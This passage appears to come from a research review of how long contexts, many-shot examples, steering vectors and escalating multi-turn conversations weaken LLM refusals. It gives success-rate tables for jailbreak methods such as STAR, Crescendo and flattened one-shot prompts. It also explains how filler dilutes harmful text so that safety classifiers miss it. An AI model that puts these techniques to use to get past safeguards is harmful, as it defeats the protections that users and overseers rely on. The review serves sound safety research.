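| Harmful examples | Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-14B, role | Llama-3.1-70B, ordinary | Llama-3.1-70B, role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 36% | 0% | 3% |
| 1 | 0% | 79% | 0% | 44% |
| 2 | 0% | 70% | 0% | 49% |
| 8 | 0% | 29% | 0% | 4% |
| 128 | 2% | 3% | 6% | 5% |
| 512 | 22% | 14% | 78% | 88% |

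The early growth could be sensitization, but an additive shift would also fit it. In Llama-3.1-70B, two examples added about 3.3 to the log-odds under the role instruction. If the true rate under the ordinary instruction started at 0.02%, the same addition would raise it only to about 0.6%, and 50 requests would most likely still produce zero cases. Distinguishing the two explanations would require many more requests or measuring the model's probabilities directly.

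With 512 examples, the role instruction made little difference. Under the ordinary instruction, doubling the examples from 256 to 512 raised the success rate from 10% to 92% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 78% in Llama-3.1-70B. That looks more like a large additive shift, or a general breakdown near the end of the context window, than a growing response to the instruction. At 512 examples, the instruction was also more than 120,000 tokens from the final request, so its influence may have faded, as the influence of instructions did in Hankache et al.'s experiment with science questions.

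The researchers measured only attack success in these runs, so a general breakdown is a real possibility. Their judge, GPT-4o, mainly decided whether a reply accepted or rejected the request, and it could count a confused reply that didn't refuse as a success. The scoring method can change a result a great deal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), sending unchanged requests several times appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check looked only for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time when a model evaluated the content of the answers.

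Anil et al. also have some evidence against sensitization. They combined many-shot prompts with an optimized string of characters that makes refusal less likely. The string had a large effect with no examples and a much smaller one with many. But they attached it to every example as well as to the final question, and it may work only in certain positions, so this isn't a clean test of the same cue in two contexts. A different jailbreak, based on wording, raised the success rate at every length they tried.

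Filler might also work by making the harmful request a smaller part of the input. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested this on 15 safety classifiers, which flag harmful text rather than answer users. When neutral filler expanded the input from about 250 words to 32,000, the share of harmful passages that the classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25%. When copies of the harmful passage filled the same space, the share fell only from 85% to 68%. Dilution therefore reduced detection more than length did. In Kim et al.'s prompts, though, the harmful request always came last, where a chat model is likely to attend to it. If dilution were the only cause, all fillers of the same length should also work about equally well, but in Qwen2.5-7B they clearly did not.

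### Newer models and long agent tasks

Filler of this kind has less effect on most newer models. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which have since been superseded. In one condition, they inserted an explicit harmful request at a random point in a book's text and ended with a neutral question about the inserted material. On average, the models avoided a fully harmful answer 100% of the time with no book text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. GPT-5.2 and both Claude models stayed at 100%. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%, which accounts for more than half of the average decline.

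This doesn't settle whether the older result still holds. The longest prompts were half as long as Kim et al.'s, whose two most dramatic failures appeared only in the last doubling of length. The prompts also contained no example exchanges, harmful or harmless. And some of the safe answers may have come from models that failed to find the request. In a parallel test with harmless requests, GPT-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 95% to 75% at 64,000 tokens.

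Fu and colleagues found a larger effect when the model had to infer the harmful request from pieces spread through the text. The average safe rate fell from 55% without filler to 42% with 64,000 tokens. As in the earlier experiments, the direction of the effect varied by model. The safe rate fell from 91% to 40% in GPT-oss-120b but rose from 44% to 60% in Qwen3-Next.

Agents can build up very long transcripts without anyone attacking them. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four agent models harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. When the padding was random tokens placed after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only halved according to its results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high.

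Grok refused less often in this test but did not become more dangerous, because at 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks halved, so some of its extra refusals may have come from confusion rather than caution. Hadeliya and colleagues also tried putting the padding before the task, which is closer to a real history, and performance declined more slowly. But the padding was still artificial and contained none of the agent's own earlier work. The experiment shows that refusal can become unstable in a long context, but it doesn't show that a real agent's history makes it more likely to cause harm.

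Tool access can also distort comparisons between agents and chatbots. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that going from conversation to tool use lowered refusal rates by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points across eight models. With the usual agent instructions, just making the tools available accounted for 35% to 88% of the drop. If an agent complies with a harmful request late in a long task and a chatbot refuses it in a fresh conversation, the tools could explain the difference. To find the effect of the history, a tester would have to send the request to the same agent, with the same tools, after a short task and after a long one.

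## Context as evidence: a Bayesian account of sudden switches

The many-shot power law describes how a model's predictions change as examples accumulate, but it has no term for a second influence, such as a cue. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025, revised March 2026), Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues proposed a formula that accounts for both influences. They treat the transcript as evidence about which character the model should play. In their account, the model switches when this evidence outweighs its initial preference for its usual character.

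### Evidence for a persona

Suppose a model can answer either as a target persona, such as a psychopath, or in some other way. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of the persona after a transcript equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times likelier the transcript is under the persona than under the alternative. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds after = log-odds before + log(probability of the transcript under the persona ÷ its probability under the alternative)

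The log-odds before the transcript are the prior, and the last term is the evidence. For psychopathy, a chat model's prior is strongly negative because its developers trained it not to give psychopathic answers. The paper calls the total a "belief", but it is only a number the researchers infer from the probabilities of the model's answers.

Bigelow and colleagues assume that each answer that doesn't fit a persona counts equally against it. Every example answer in their prompts fits the target persona, so the examples count only against the alternative. On this assumption alone, the evidence for the target persona would grow in proportion to the number of examples, *N*.

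Real models respond less and less to each new example. To allow for this, the researchers use the power law and let the *n*th example contribute *A*/*n*ᵅ, where *A* is a constant and *α* lies between 0 and 1. Together, *N* examples contribute approximately *A N*¹⁻ᵅ/(1 − *α*), which they write as *γN*¹⁻ᵅ. If *α* is 0.5, a prompt needs four times as many examples to supply twice the evidence.

### Steering a model from the inside

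The second influence in the formula is activation steering, in which the experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations at one layer while the model runs. Bigelow et al. built the vector with a standard method. They ran the model on two sets of text, one in character and one not, averaged the last-token activations within each set, and subtracted one average from the other. Arditi and colleagues had found their refusal direction in much the same way. Multiplying the vector by a number *m* sets the strength of the push, and a negative *m* pushes the model away from the persona.

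There is a simple reason to expect such a push to shift the log-odds by a constant. Suppose the log-odds of the persona are a weighted sum of the activations, *w*·*v*, plus a constant. Adding *m* times the steering vector *d* gives

*w*·(*v* + *md*) = *w*·*v* + *m*(*w*·*d*)

The push therefore adds *m* times a fixed number, whatever the activations were beforehand. This argument relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode concepts as directions in activation space. Because the added amount doesn't depend on the transcript, the researchers interpret steering as a change in the prior.

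### The switching point

Putting the pieces together gives the full formula:

log-odds = *a*·*m* + *b* + *γN*¹⁻ᵅ

Here *m* is the steering strength and *a* is the log-odds that each unit of steering adds. The baseline *b* is the log-odds with no steering and no examples. *N* is the number of examples, *γ* sets how much evidence they supply, and *α* sets how quickly later examples lose their effect. In the earlier formula for cues, *a* stood for what the context adds, which is *γN*¹⁻ᵅ here. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*^(−log-odds)), converts the log-odds into a probability. One of the paper's equations has the opposite sign, which would make the behavior rarer as examples accumulate.

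The switching point *N*\* is the number of examples at which the log-odds reach zero and the probability reaches 50%:

*N*\* = [−(*a*·*m* + *b*)/*γ*]^(1/(1−*α*))

If *a*·*m* + *b* is already positive, the model is past the switch before it receives any examples.

In the earlier worked example, the log-odds of a declaration of love were −6 in a fresh conversation, so *b* is −6. If *γ* is 1 and *α* is 0.5, the evidence is the square root of the number of examples. Twenty-five examples then add 5 to the log-odds, as much as the hour of intimate conversation did, and the switch comes at 36 examples, where the log-odds reach zero. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds moves the switch to 16 examples.

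| Examples | Evidence | Probability, no push | Probability, push of +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 9 | 3 | 4.7% | 27% |
| 16 | 4 | 12% | 50% |
| 25 | 5 | 27% | 73% |
| 36 | 6 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 8 | 88% | 98% |

As with the power law, the switch is gradual. The probability rises from 10% at about 14 examples to 90% at about 67, and the 36th example raises it only from 48% to 50%. A small push can still move the switching point substantially. For example, a push of −2 would delay it from 36 examples to 64.

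### How well the formula predicts behavior

In the main tests, the model had to say whether each statement in five sets of 1,000 was something it would say. The sets covered psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the view that life has no meaning. The answer that fitted the persona was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the rest, so a model couldn't match the persona just by agreeing.

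The prompts contained up to 128 examples. For each combination of prompt length and steering strength, the researchers drew 100 random sequences of examples, read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, and averaged them. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, small models from 2024. They fitted the four constants separately for each model and persona.

They then used the formula to predict averages left out of the fitting. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. For switching points, it was 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. The formula also worked for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, with a correlation of 0.98, although that model adopted the personas after only a few examples. The formula was less accurate for traits the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science, where the correlation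 was 0.87.

These figures are impressive for a formula with four constants, but the test was easier than it sounds. The researchers held out steering strengths, not prompt lengths. They predicted the curve for one strength after fitting the formula to curves for others, many of them at the same prompt lengths. This did not test whether the formula could predict a switch at 60 examples from a model's behavior at 5. Many of the averages also lay on long plateaus near 100%, which almost any S-shaped curve would match, so the researchers gave these points less weight in the fitting.

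Steering also has limits. In Llama-3.1-8B, the expected S-shaped response held for strengths up to 3 for the three harmful personas and up to 1.5 for the other two. At much greater strengths, answers fell back toward 50–50, even after many examples. In another small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

### An earlier Bayesian law, and what training changes

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, had already treated examples as evidence. With two possible concepts, their law amounts to

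log-odds of the target concept = log(*ρ*₊/*ρ*₋) + *K* × *n* × log(*P*₊/*P*₋)

where *ρ*₊ and *ρ*₋ are the prior probabilities of the target and the alternative, *P*₊ and *P*₋ are the probabilities they assign to a typical example, *n* is the number of examples, and *K* measures how efficiently the model learns from each. The evidence grows in a straight line, with no discount for later examples.

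They tried to predict results for long prompts from results for short ones. In small models trained on artificial data, they fitted the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest. Their law had an average error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law and more for two other formulas. But when they fitted the curves of seven released models with 1 to 405 billion weights, the four formulas did about equally well, with average errors between 0.160 and 0.168. Because formulas with no Bayesian basis fitted about as well, they don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

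They also compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after its training as an assistant. The training lowered the prior probability of harmful behavior, but enough examples still brought the behavior back. In the worked example, that would be like lowering *b* from −6 to −8, which moves the switching point from 36 examples to 64 but doesn't remove it. Anil and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from their power law. However, these curves describe the probabilities that the model assigns to given answers, and Kim and colleagues found with the same model that these probabilities can rise without the model complying more often.

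A good fit also doesn't show what computation produces the curve. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, fitted a version of Bigelow et al.'s formula to a task in which Llama-3.1-8B continued random walks through a network of words. They concluded that the model both inferred the network's overall structure and copied steps it had recently seen.

In direct tests, how closely language models follow Bayes' theorem depends on the model and on whether it reasons before answering. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models follow the theorem more closely. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked five models to tell apart invented proteins, giving them the prior probabilities and the exact reliability of each laboratory test. When the models answered without reasoning, their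 probabilities were far from correct after only a few test results, but the three newer models came very close when they reasoned first. Bigelow et al. took their measurements from a single token with no reasoning before it, so their constants may not apply to a model that reasons before it answers.

### Does context make the push stronger?

The formula allows an additive shift but no sensitization, so the push adds 2 to the log-odds in every row of the table, however many examples come before it. The tests support this only indirectly. Bigelow and colleagues show that steering shifts the curves sideways with little change in shape, but they don't compare their formula with one in which the push grows stronger as examples accumulate. Averaging over 100 sequences also makes the comparison harder. If half the sequences leave the model at 5% and half at 95%, the average is 50%. A push that adds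 2 to the log-odds in every sequence raises the two groups to 28% and 99%, and the average to 64%. Calculated from the averages, the push appears to add only 0.6. The apparent strength of a push can therefore change with the length of the context just because the sequences vary more at some lengths than at others.

Averages can also hide cases in which steering backfires. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that steering worked on average with all seven prompt types they tried, but its effect varied widely between inputs and was often the opposite of what was intended. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes similar results by Tan and colleagues on questions from the same collection that Bigelow et al. used.

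In one case, a conversation even reversed the effect of steering. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, steered Gemma 3 27B in a direction that made it answer "yes" more often in an empty context. After a conversation in which the assistant talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god, the same steering made the model answer "no" more often to questions about chakras. After a conversation about machine consciousness, steering worked as it had in the empty context. This is only one reversal, and the direction tracked factual truth rather than a persona, but it shows that *a* isn't always constant.

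Even a perfect fit would not show that a cue in the conversation works the way steering does, because a cue arrives once, as text, whereas Bigelow et al. steered the model the whole time it read the examples. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a record of coin tosses and added a steering vector only at the end of the record, which shifted the model's prediction for the next toss. After sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the shift remained in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% of the effect of real tosses. A neutral passage of the same length left the shift in place, so the new evidence must have removed it. In the newer Qwen3.8-27B, the shift lasted about as well as the effect of real tosses.

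A better test would use text instead of steering, as *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) does. The experimenters give an agent a claim about tomorrow's temperature in Boston and change the number to make the claim more or less plausible. They also add background text, such as news of a heat wave or a cold snap, and measure how far it shifts the point at which the agent adopts the claim. Comparing the slopes of the adoption curves would show whether the background also made the agent more sensitive to plausibility.

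### Is a conversation evidence in the same sense?

A conversation is much less uniform than a list of examples that all fit the same persona. In Bigelow et al.'s derivation, an example that contradicts the persona cancels one that fits it. With the constants from the worked example, thirty fitting answers and five contrary ones would supply 4.2 units of evidence, compared with 5.9 for thirty-five fitting ones. But Bigelow et al. didn't test this cancellation, because their prompts contained no contrary examples. It is also unclear how to count a turn about the weather, which fits both the persona and the alternative.

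The formula also requires the probability to rise with every fitting example, but Kim and colleagues found cases in which it didn't. In Llama-3.1-70B with the role instruction, compliance jumped after two harmful examples, nearly vanished as more were added, and returned only when the context was almost full. No choice of the four constants can produce that dip. Meaningless Latin text also raised compliance, though it doesn't seem to be evidence for any particular persona.

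Lampinen and colleagues give the best indication that free conversation can have a large effect of this general kind. After the chakra conversation, Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general science questions fell only from 99% to 95%. Another model had written the conversation, so the effect doesn't depend on Gemma having produced the replies itself. Science fiction stories had much less effect on Gemma's internal representation of what was true. One possible Bayesian explanation is that a story is weak evidence about the character the assistant is playing.

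The Bayesian account has more trouble explaining how quickly some changes happen. When Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemma a script in which two language models argue about whether they are conscious, its internal representation of the true answers flipped back and forth with the speaker. In the worked example, by contrast, one contrary answer after 36 fitting ones would lower the log-odds by only about 0.25. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model represents the current role rather than a slowly accumulating belief. Defenders of the account could reply that a change of speaker is very strong evidence about the current role. But unless they specify in advance how much evidence each turn provides, the account could explain almost any result.

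The same information can also influence a model more or less depending on its form. Li and colleagues measured how many new coin tosses it took to match the influence of 64 old ones. Across nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, it took between 20 and 53 new tosses when the prompt listed each old toss, and between 9 and 151 when it gave only the totals. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, it took between 58 and 67 in either form. If this holds for conversations, replacing old turns with a summary could move the switching point in either direction, even if the summary is accurate.

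Taking part in a conversation can also change a model's judgment. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) asked models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to judge who was in the wrong in disputes posted on Reddit. Models that discussed the dispute with a simulated user sided with that user more often than models that only read the same facts.

Part of a conversation's transcript is the model's own output, which would be a poor source of evidence for an ideal Bayesian. When the order of examples carries no information, an ideal Bayesian's predictions have the martingale property, which means that if it generates more examples from its own predictions and then reads them, its average prediction doesn't change. If such a model starts with a 0.25% chance of adopting a persona, a few runs may adopt it and keep it, but the rate across all runs should remain 0.25%. Falck, Wang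 and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested language models for this property and found violations, which they regard as falsifying the claim that in-context learning is Bayesian. Their test doesn't apply directly to real conversations, where the order of turns matters. But if a model's own replies made a behavior more common across many runs, with nothing new from the user, this kind of Bayesian updating couldn't explain the increase.

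## Escalating conversations and the causal role of history

In a multi-turn jailbreak, a user elicits a harmful answer over several messages. The user usually starts with questions that almost any model would answer, then asks for a little more in each message. The target model writes the earlier replies itself, whereas in a many-shot prompt the tester writes them, so in the Bayesian account the model has produced some of the evidence. Self-conditioning is the influence of a model's own earlier replies on its later ones.

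Multi-turn jailbreaks often succeed where direct requests fail. Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) reports that multi-turn attacks on eight open-weight models succeeded 2 to 10 times as often as single-turn ones. A ratio like this can't show that the history caused the failures, because a conversation also gives the attacker more tries and a chance to read each reply before writing the next message. The wording of the requests often differs too. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu et al., 2026) found that the advantage of conversations over single prompts grew as the number of turns rose from two to six. But a separate system wrote the single prompts, so they were not the final messages of the same conversations.

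### The same final message, with and without history

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, ran a closer comparison on seven models. They used GPT-5 to generate 1,500 scripts of five user messages each, 1,000 about illegal activities and 500 about offensive content. Each script began with general questions and ended with a harmful request. The model received either all five messages in order, answering each one, or only the last message in a fresh conversation. The last message contained the full request, so it made sense on its own, unlike Roose's "yes! please tell me."

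The table gives the share of final requests that got a harmful answer. The log-odds column is calculated from the two rates for illegal activities.

| Model | Illegal, no history | Illegal, history | Change in log-odds | Offensive, no history | Offensive, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | +4.3 | 88.0% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | +1.4 | 73.8% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | +0.7 | 78.8% | 84.6% |
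| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | +0.9 | 78.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | +0.2 | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | +2.8 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | −1.9 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o Mini almost always refused the illegal requests when they came alone, but complied with a third of them after four earlier questions and answers. The model received the same 1,000 final messages in both cases, so chance can't explain a gap this large. This is good evidence that conversation history can cause a failure.

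The rate for GPT-4o also rose by 32 percentage points, but it started much higher, so its shift in log-odds was only about a third as large. Claude 3 Haiku's log-odds shifted more than GPT-4o's, although it looks nearly immune in percentage terms. Haiku's rate without history is based on about one failure in 1,000, so the size of its shift is very uncertain. Still, the result suggests that the conversation moved Haiku toward the threshold, and that Haiku stayed safe because it started far away.

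Conversation history sometimes made models more cautious. For offensive content, the rate fell by about 8 points in GPT-4o and 11 points in GPT-5 Mini. In preliminary tests, Kumarappan and Mujoo also found that models refused more when the sensitive topic was mentioned more often in the conversation. Whether history makes a model more or less cautious therefore depends on what the conversation contains.

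Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with only 0.10% of requests that included conversation history, averaged over the two categories. In some cases a safety filter blocked the request before the model generated any text, and the researchers counted these blocks as refusals. The figure therefore measures the filter and the model together, and doesn't show how much the history affected the model itself.

The judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was lenient. It counted any reply with practical detail about an illegal activity as a success, including one that described the common habits of burglars after stressing that the information was for prevention. For offensive content, its instructions treated quotation marks or bold text as signs of compliance, which may partly explain why five models appeared to comply with more than 70% of the offensive requests even without history. The same judge scored both conditions,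 so leniency alone is unlikely to have created GPT-4o Mini's jump, but the jump may represent less harm than its size would indicate.

The design also doesn't show which part of the history caused the effect. It could be the topic, the model's own replies, or just the fact that the assistant had already been answering questions. The experiment had no condition with four unrelated questions and answers, although Kim and colleagues had found that even one harmless exchange could greatly raise compliance. Kumarappan and Mujoo had also tried several kinds of script and kept the most effective, so an average escalating conversation may have a smaller effect. Like the many-shot experiments, this one used a single version of each request, so it can't distinguish an additive shift from sensitization.

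### Editing the earlier turns

*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed the conversation history while keeping the final request the same. Its method, STAR, uses a second model to hold a conversation of up to seven turns with the target model, framed by a professional role. GPT-4o scores each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as a failure. On 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, failure rates ranged from 74% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other targets were GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models. All five models were already several generations old when the paper appeared, so these rates are out of date.

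To test whether the earlier turns caused compliance, the researchers edited them in several ways and sent the same final request each time.

| Change to the history | Effect on compliance | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the scenes | Substantial fall | The story lost its order |
| Cut each scene to 30% or 50% of its text | Fall | Both content and length |
| Keep the last two scenes instead of only the last | Lower with two than with one | The opening was missing in both cases |
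| Insert a refusal | Fall at every position, larger near the end | The history became slightly longer |
| Replace the first scene with a refusal | One of the largest falls | The opening disappeared |

The final request was always the same, so these differences must come from the history. Shuffling is the most informative edit because it keeps the same scenes and total length. It would have made no difference if only the amount of text mattered, or if each scene added a fixed amount of evidence regardless of order. Li and colleagues conclude that compliance depends on the path of the conversation as well as its content. That seems right, but a simpler reason may be that the final request no longer followed from the jumbled story, since a confused answer would also get a low compliance score.

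Adding a second scene reduced compliance, which fits poorly with the idea that context steadily accumulates. The researchers suggest that the middle of a conversation acts as noise once its opening is gone. The inserted refusals do fit the Bayesian account's untested prediction that contrary evidence pushes the model back. However, a late refusal had more effect here than an early one, and the formula of Bigelow and colleagues has no term for position.

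Li and colleagues also removed the accumulated history and sent each message separately. On 100 requests from a second collection, JailbreakBench, this reduced Llama-3-8B's failure rate by 25.5 points, the largest effect of any component they removed. Removing the role reduced the rate by 17.8 points, and removing the step that softened the wording of the request reduced it by 11.6.

The complete method succeeded on 94% of JailbreakBench requests against this model. If that was the baseline, about 68% still succeeded without history, a fall of about 2 in log-odds. History mattered, but most of the successes didn't need it. Some may have occurred because the attacker still had several tries at each request. Some later messages may also have stopped making sense without the earlier ones, which would exaggerate the effect of removing the history.

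The researchers also edited the history by replacing the target's refusals with harmless replies before continuing. Their insertion test found that a refusal left in the transcript makes later compliance less likely. When they turned off the retry step, which left refusals in the history, the failure rate fell by 19.7 points, although the attacker also had fewer tries. Someone using an ordinary chatbot can't rewrite its replies, so STAR's failure rates are weak evidence of how often an unedited conversation would lead to the same result.

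### An abrupt drop in the refusal signal

If conversations weaken refusal gradually, the internal refusal signal should fall over many turns. Li and colleagues tested this in Llama-3-8B by measuring how far its activations extended along the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. At the final layer, the value was 2.35 for the original harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of the STAR conversation, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third.

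The signal fell at every step, but 94% of the total drop came at the first turn, when almost no conversation had accumulated. The reading was 2.35 for the plain request and 0.13 after a reworded version with a professional role attached, so this drop mostly measures the difference between two ways of asking. Only the small decline from 0.13 to −0.008 could reflect accumulation, and even that is uncertain because each turn brought a new message. A reading for the third message sent on its own would have helped to separate the effect of accumulation from the effect of wording.

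Li and colleagues describe the readings as a progressive drift away from refusal, but they also conclude that a failure can happen without gradual erosion. The second description fits the numbers better. Their map of the model's final-layer activations also shows one large jump followed by small steps. So a sudden change in the replies could come from a sudden change inside the model, without a long, hidden decline first.

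A low refusal reading isn't a reliable sign of danger, either. The researchers note that harmless conversations, such as technical discussions and creative writing, also have low readings. Attacks can also succeed without a low reading. Two other multi-turn methods, X-Teaming and ActorAttack, left the reading substantially positive in Llama-3-8B but still succeeded on 85.5% and 79% of the HarmBench requests, compared with 89% for STAR. Work by Joad and colleagues on multiple refusal directions suggests that the final-layer reading may miss part of what controls refusal.

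### Fifty-one replies to a persistent user

Most multi-turn experiments end after a few turns, often as soon as the attack succeeds. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) continued their conversations past that point. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B on two opening requests, one for specialized medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the original goal. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labeled every reply safe or unsafe.

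In the short conversations, the researchers generated two versions of every message and reply, and followed every branch. This produced 2,048 paths through each conversation, and they repeated the process with ten random seeds. The long conversations had too many branches to follow, so the researchers sampled 2,500 single paths for each model and request. The table gives the share of replies labeled safe at three points. The figures for the sixth reply come from the short conversations.

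| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | Fifty-first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Averaged over the six rows, the safe rate fell from 96% to 49% over the first six replies, then to 31% over the next 45. Most of the decline came early, as it did in the STAR readings, but here it continued much longer. These are rates for individual replies, so extra chances to fail can't by themselves explain the decline. But they include conversations that already contained an unsafe reply. If one unsafe reply makes the next more likely, a few early failures could lower the safe rate at every later turn, even if conversations without a failure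 became no riskier.

The user's messages changed during the conversation and might have become more effective. Salmani and Lewis checked for this by running the classifier on those messages too. In the long conversations, the share of safe user messages rose over time while the share of safe assistant replies fell, so increasingly harmful wording in the latest message doesn't explain the decline. But once the assistant has started to help, the user may only need to ask for the next detail, and that message can look harmless out of context.

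Salmani and Lewis warn that their results don't show that accumulated context is the only cause. The number of turns, the user's earlier messages and the assistant's earlier replies all grew together, and the experiment didn't separate their effects. They also note that the accumulating adversarial text could influence the classifier. Repeating the original request after 10, 20 and 50 replies would test the effect of history while keeping the final message fixed. For now, the experiment shows that safety on the first turn doesn't reliably predict safety under sustained pressure, at least for these models and two requests.

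### Search budgets and judges

Multi-turn attacks may look powerful mainly because attackers get many tries and researchers count success generously. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives this view considerable support. The researchers ran five published attack methods on the same 159 HarmBench requests, both in their original configurations, with up to 50 interactions with the target, and under a shared limit of ten interactions with no restarts. They also compared each method's own judge with a stricter rule that counted a success only when three judges agreed.

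The results for GPT-4o show how much these choices matter.

| Attack method | Original budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Original budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |
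| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |

Chain of Attack has the highest success rate in the first column, but that rate halves when both the budget and the judges are controlled. Stricter judging accounts for almost all of Foot-In-The-Door's drop. Under the same controls, the five methods had success rates of only 7.6% to 25.2% on GPT-5. Comparisons between papers are therefore unreliable. In Li and colleagues' table, for instance, Crescendo succeeded on 46% of requests to GPT-4o, below the 70.5% they list for a single-turn method.

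Yet Crescendo, which escalates gradually, still succeeded on two thirds of the requests to GPT-4o under the tightest controls. Zhang and colleagues did not give a single-turn attack the same budget, so we can't tell from their results whether the turns added anything. The results do suggest that conversation could help an attacker learn from the replies and find a better final request, even if the model's threshold never moves. Crescendo and XTeaming, the two methods in which the attacker wrote each message after reading the previous replies, did best under the combined controls. Learning from replies can't explain the result of Kumarappan and Mujoo, who fixed their messages in advance.

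Judges can also disagree widely about the same set of attacks. Song and colleagues measured a success rate of 83% against a small DeepSeek model when Llama Guard judged the replies, but 27% when GPT-4o-mini did. People who checked a sample of the replies found that Llama Guard had flagged 60% of the DeepSeek model's harmless replies, but only 2.4% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. Salmani and Lewis used a later version of Llama Guard. A constant bias would not create a decline from one turn to the next, but it does make their exact percentages doubtful.

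### Putting the whole conversation into one message

If a jailbreak conversation works by gradually changing the model, putting all of its messages into one should make it less effective. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, tested this with 537 conversations that professional testers had used to jailbreak models. They removed the model's replies and combined the user's messages into one prompt, using three layouts. They counted a reply as harmful if it scored at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

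| Model | Original conversation | Single prompt, range over three layouts | Best of the three layouts for each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

The paper's headline gain of 17.5 points comes from the last column for GPT-4o, where the single prompt gets three tries and the conversation gets one. With one layout at a time, flattening raised the success rate for Mistral, lowered it for Llama and had mixed effects on GPT-4o. Every layout still kept most of the original success rate with prompts 60% shorter on average, so the back-and-forth was mostly unnecessary for these attacks.

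That is a problem for the claim that turns themselves lower the threshold, but less of a problem for the claim that context does. The combined prompt still contained all the earlier user messages, and Ha and colleagues did not test the final request without them. The combined prompt also did not entirely remove self-conditioning, because it asked the model to answer the items in order, so the model's earlier answers were already in the context when it reached the last item.

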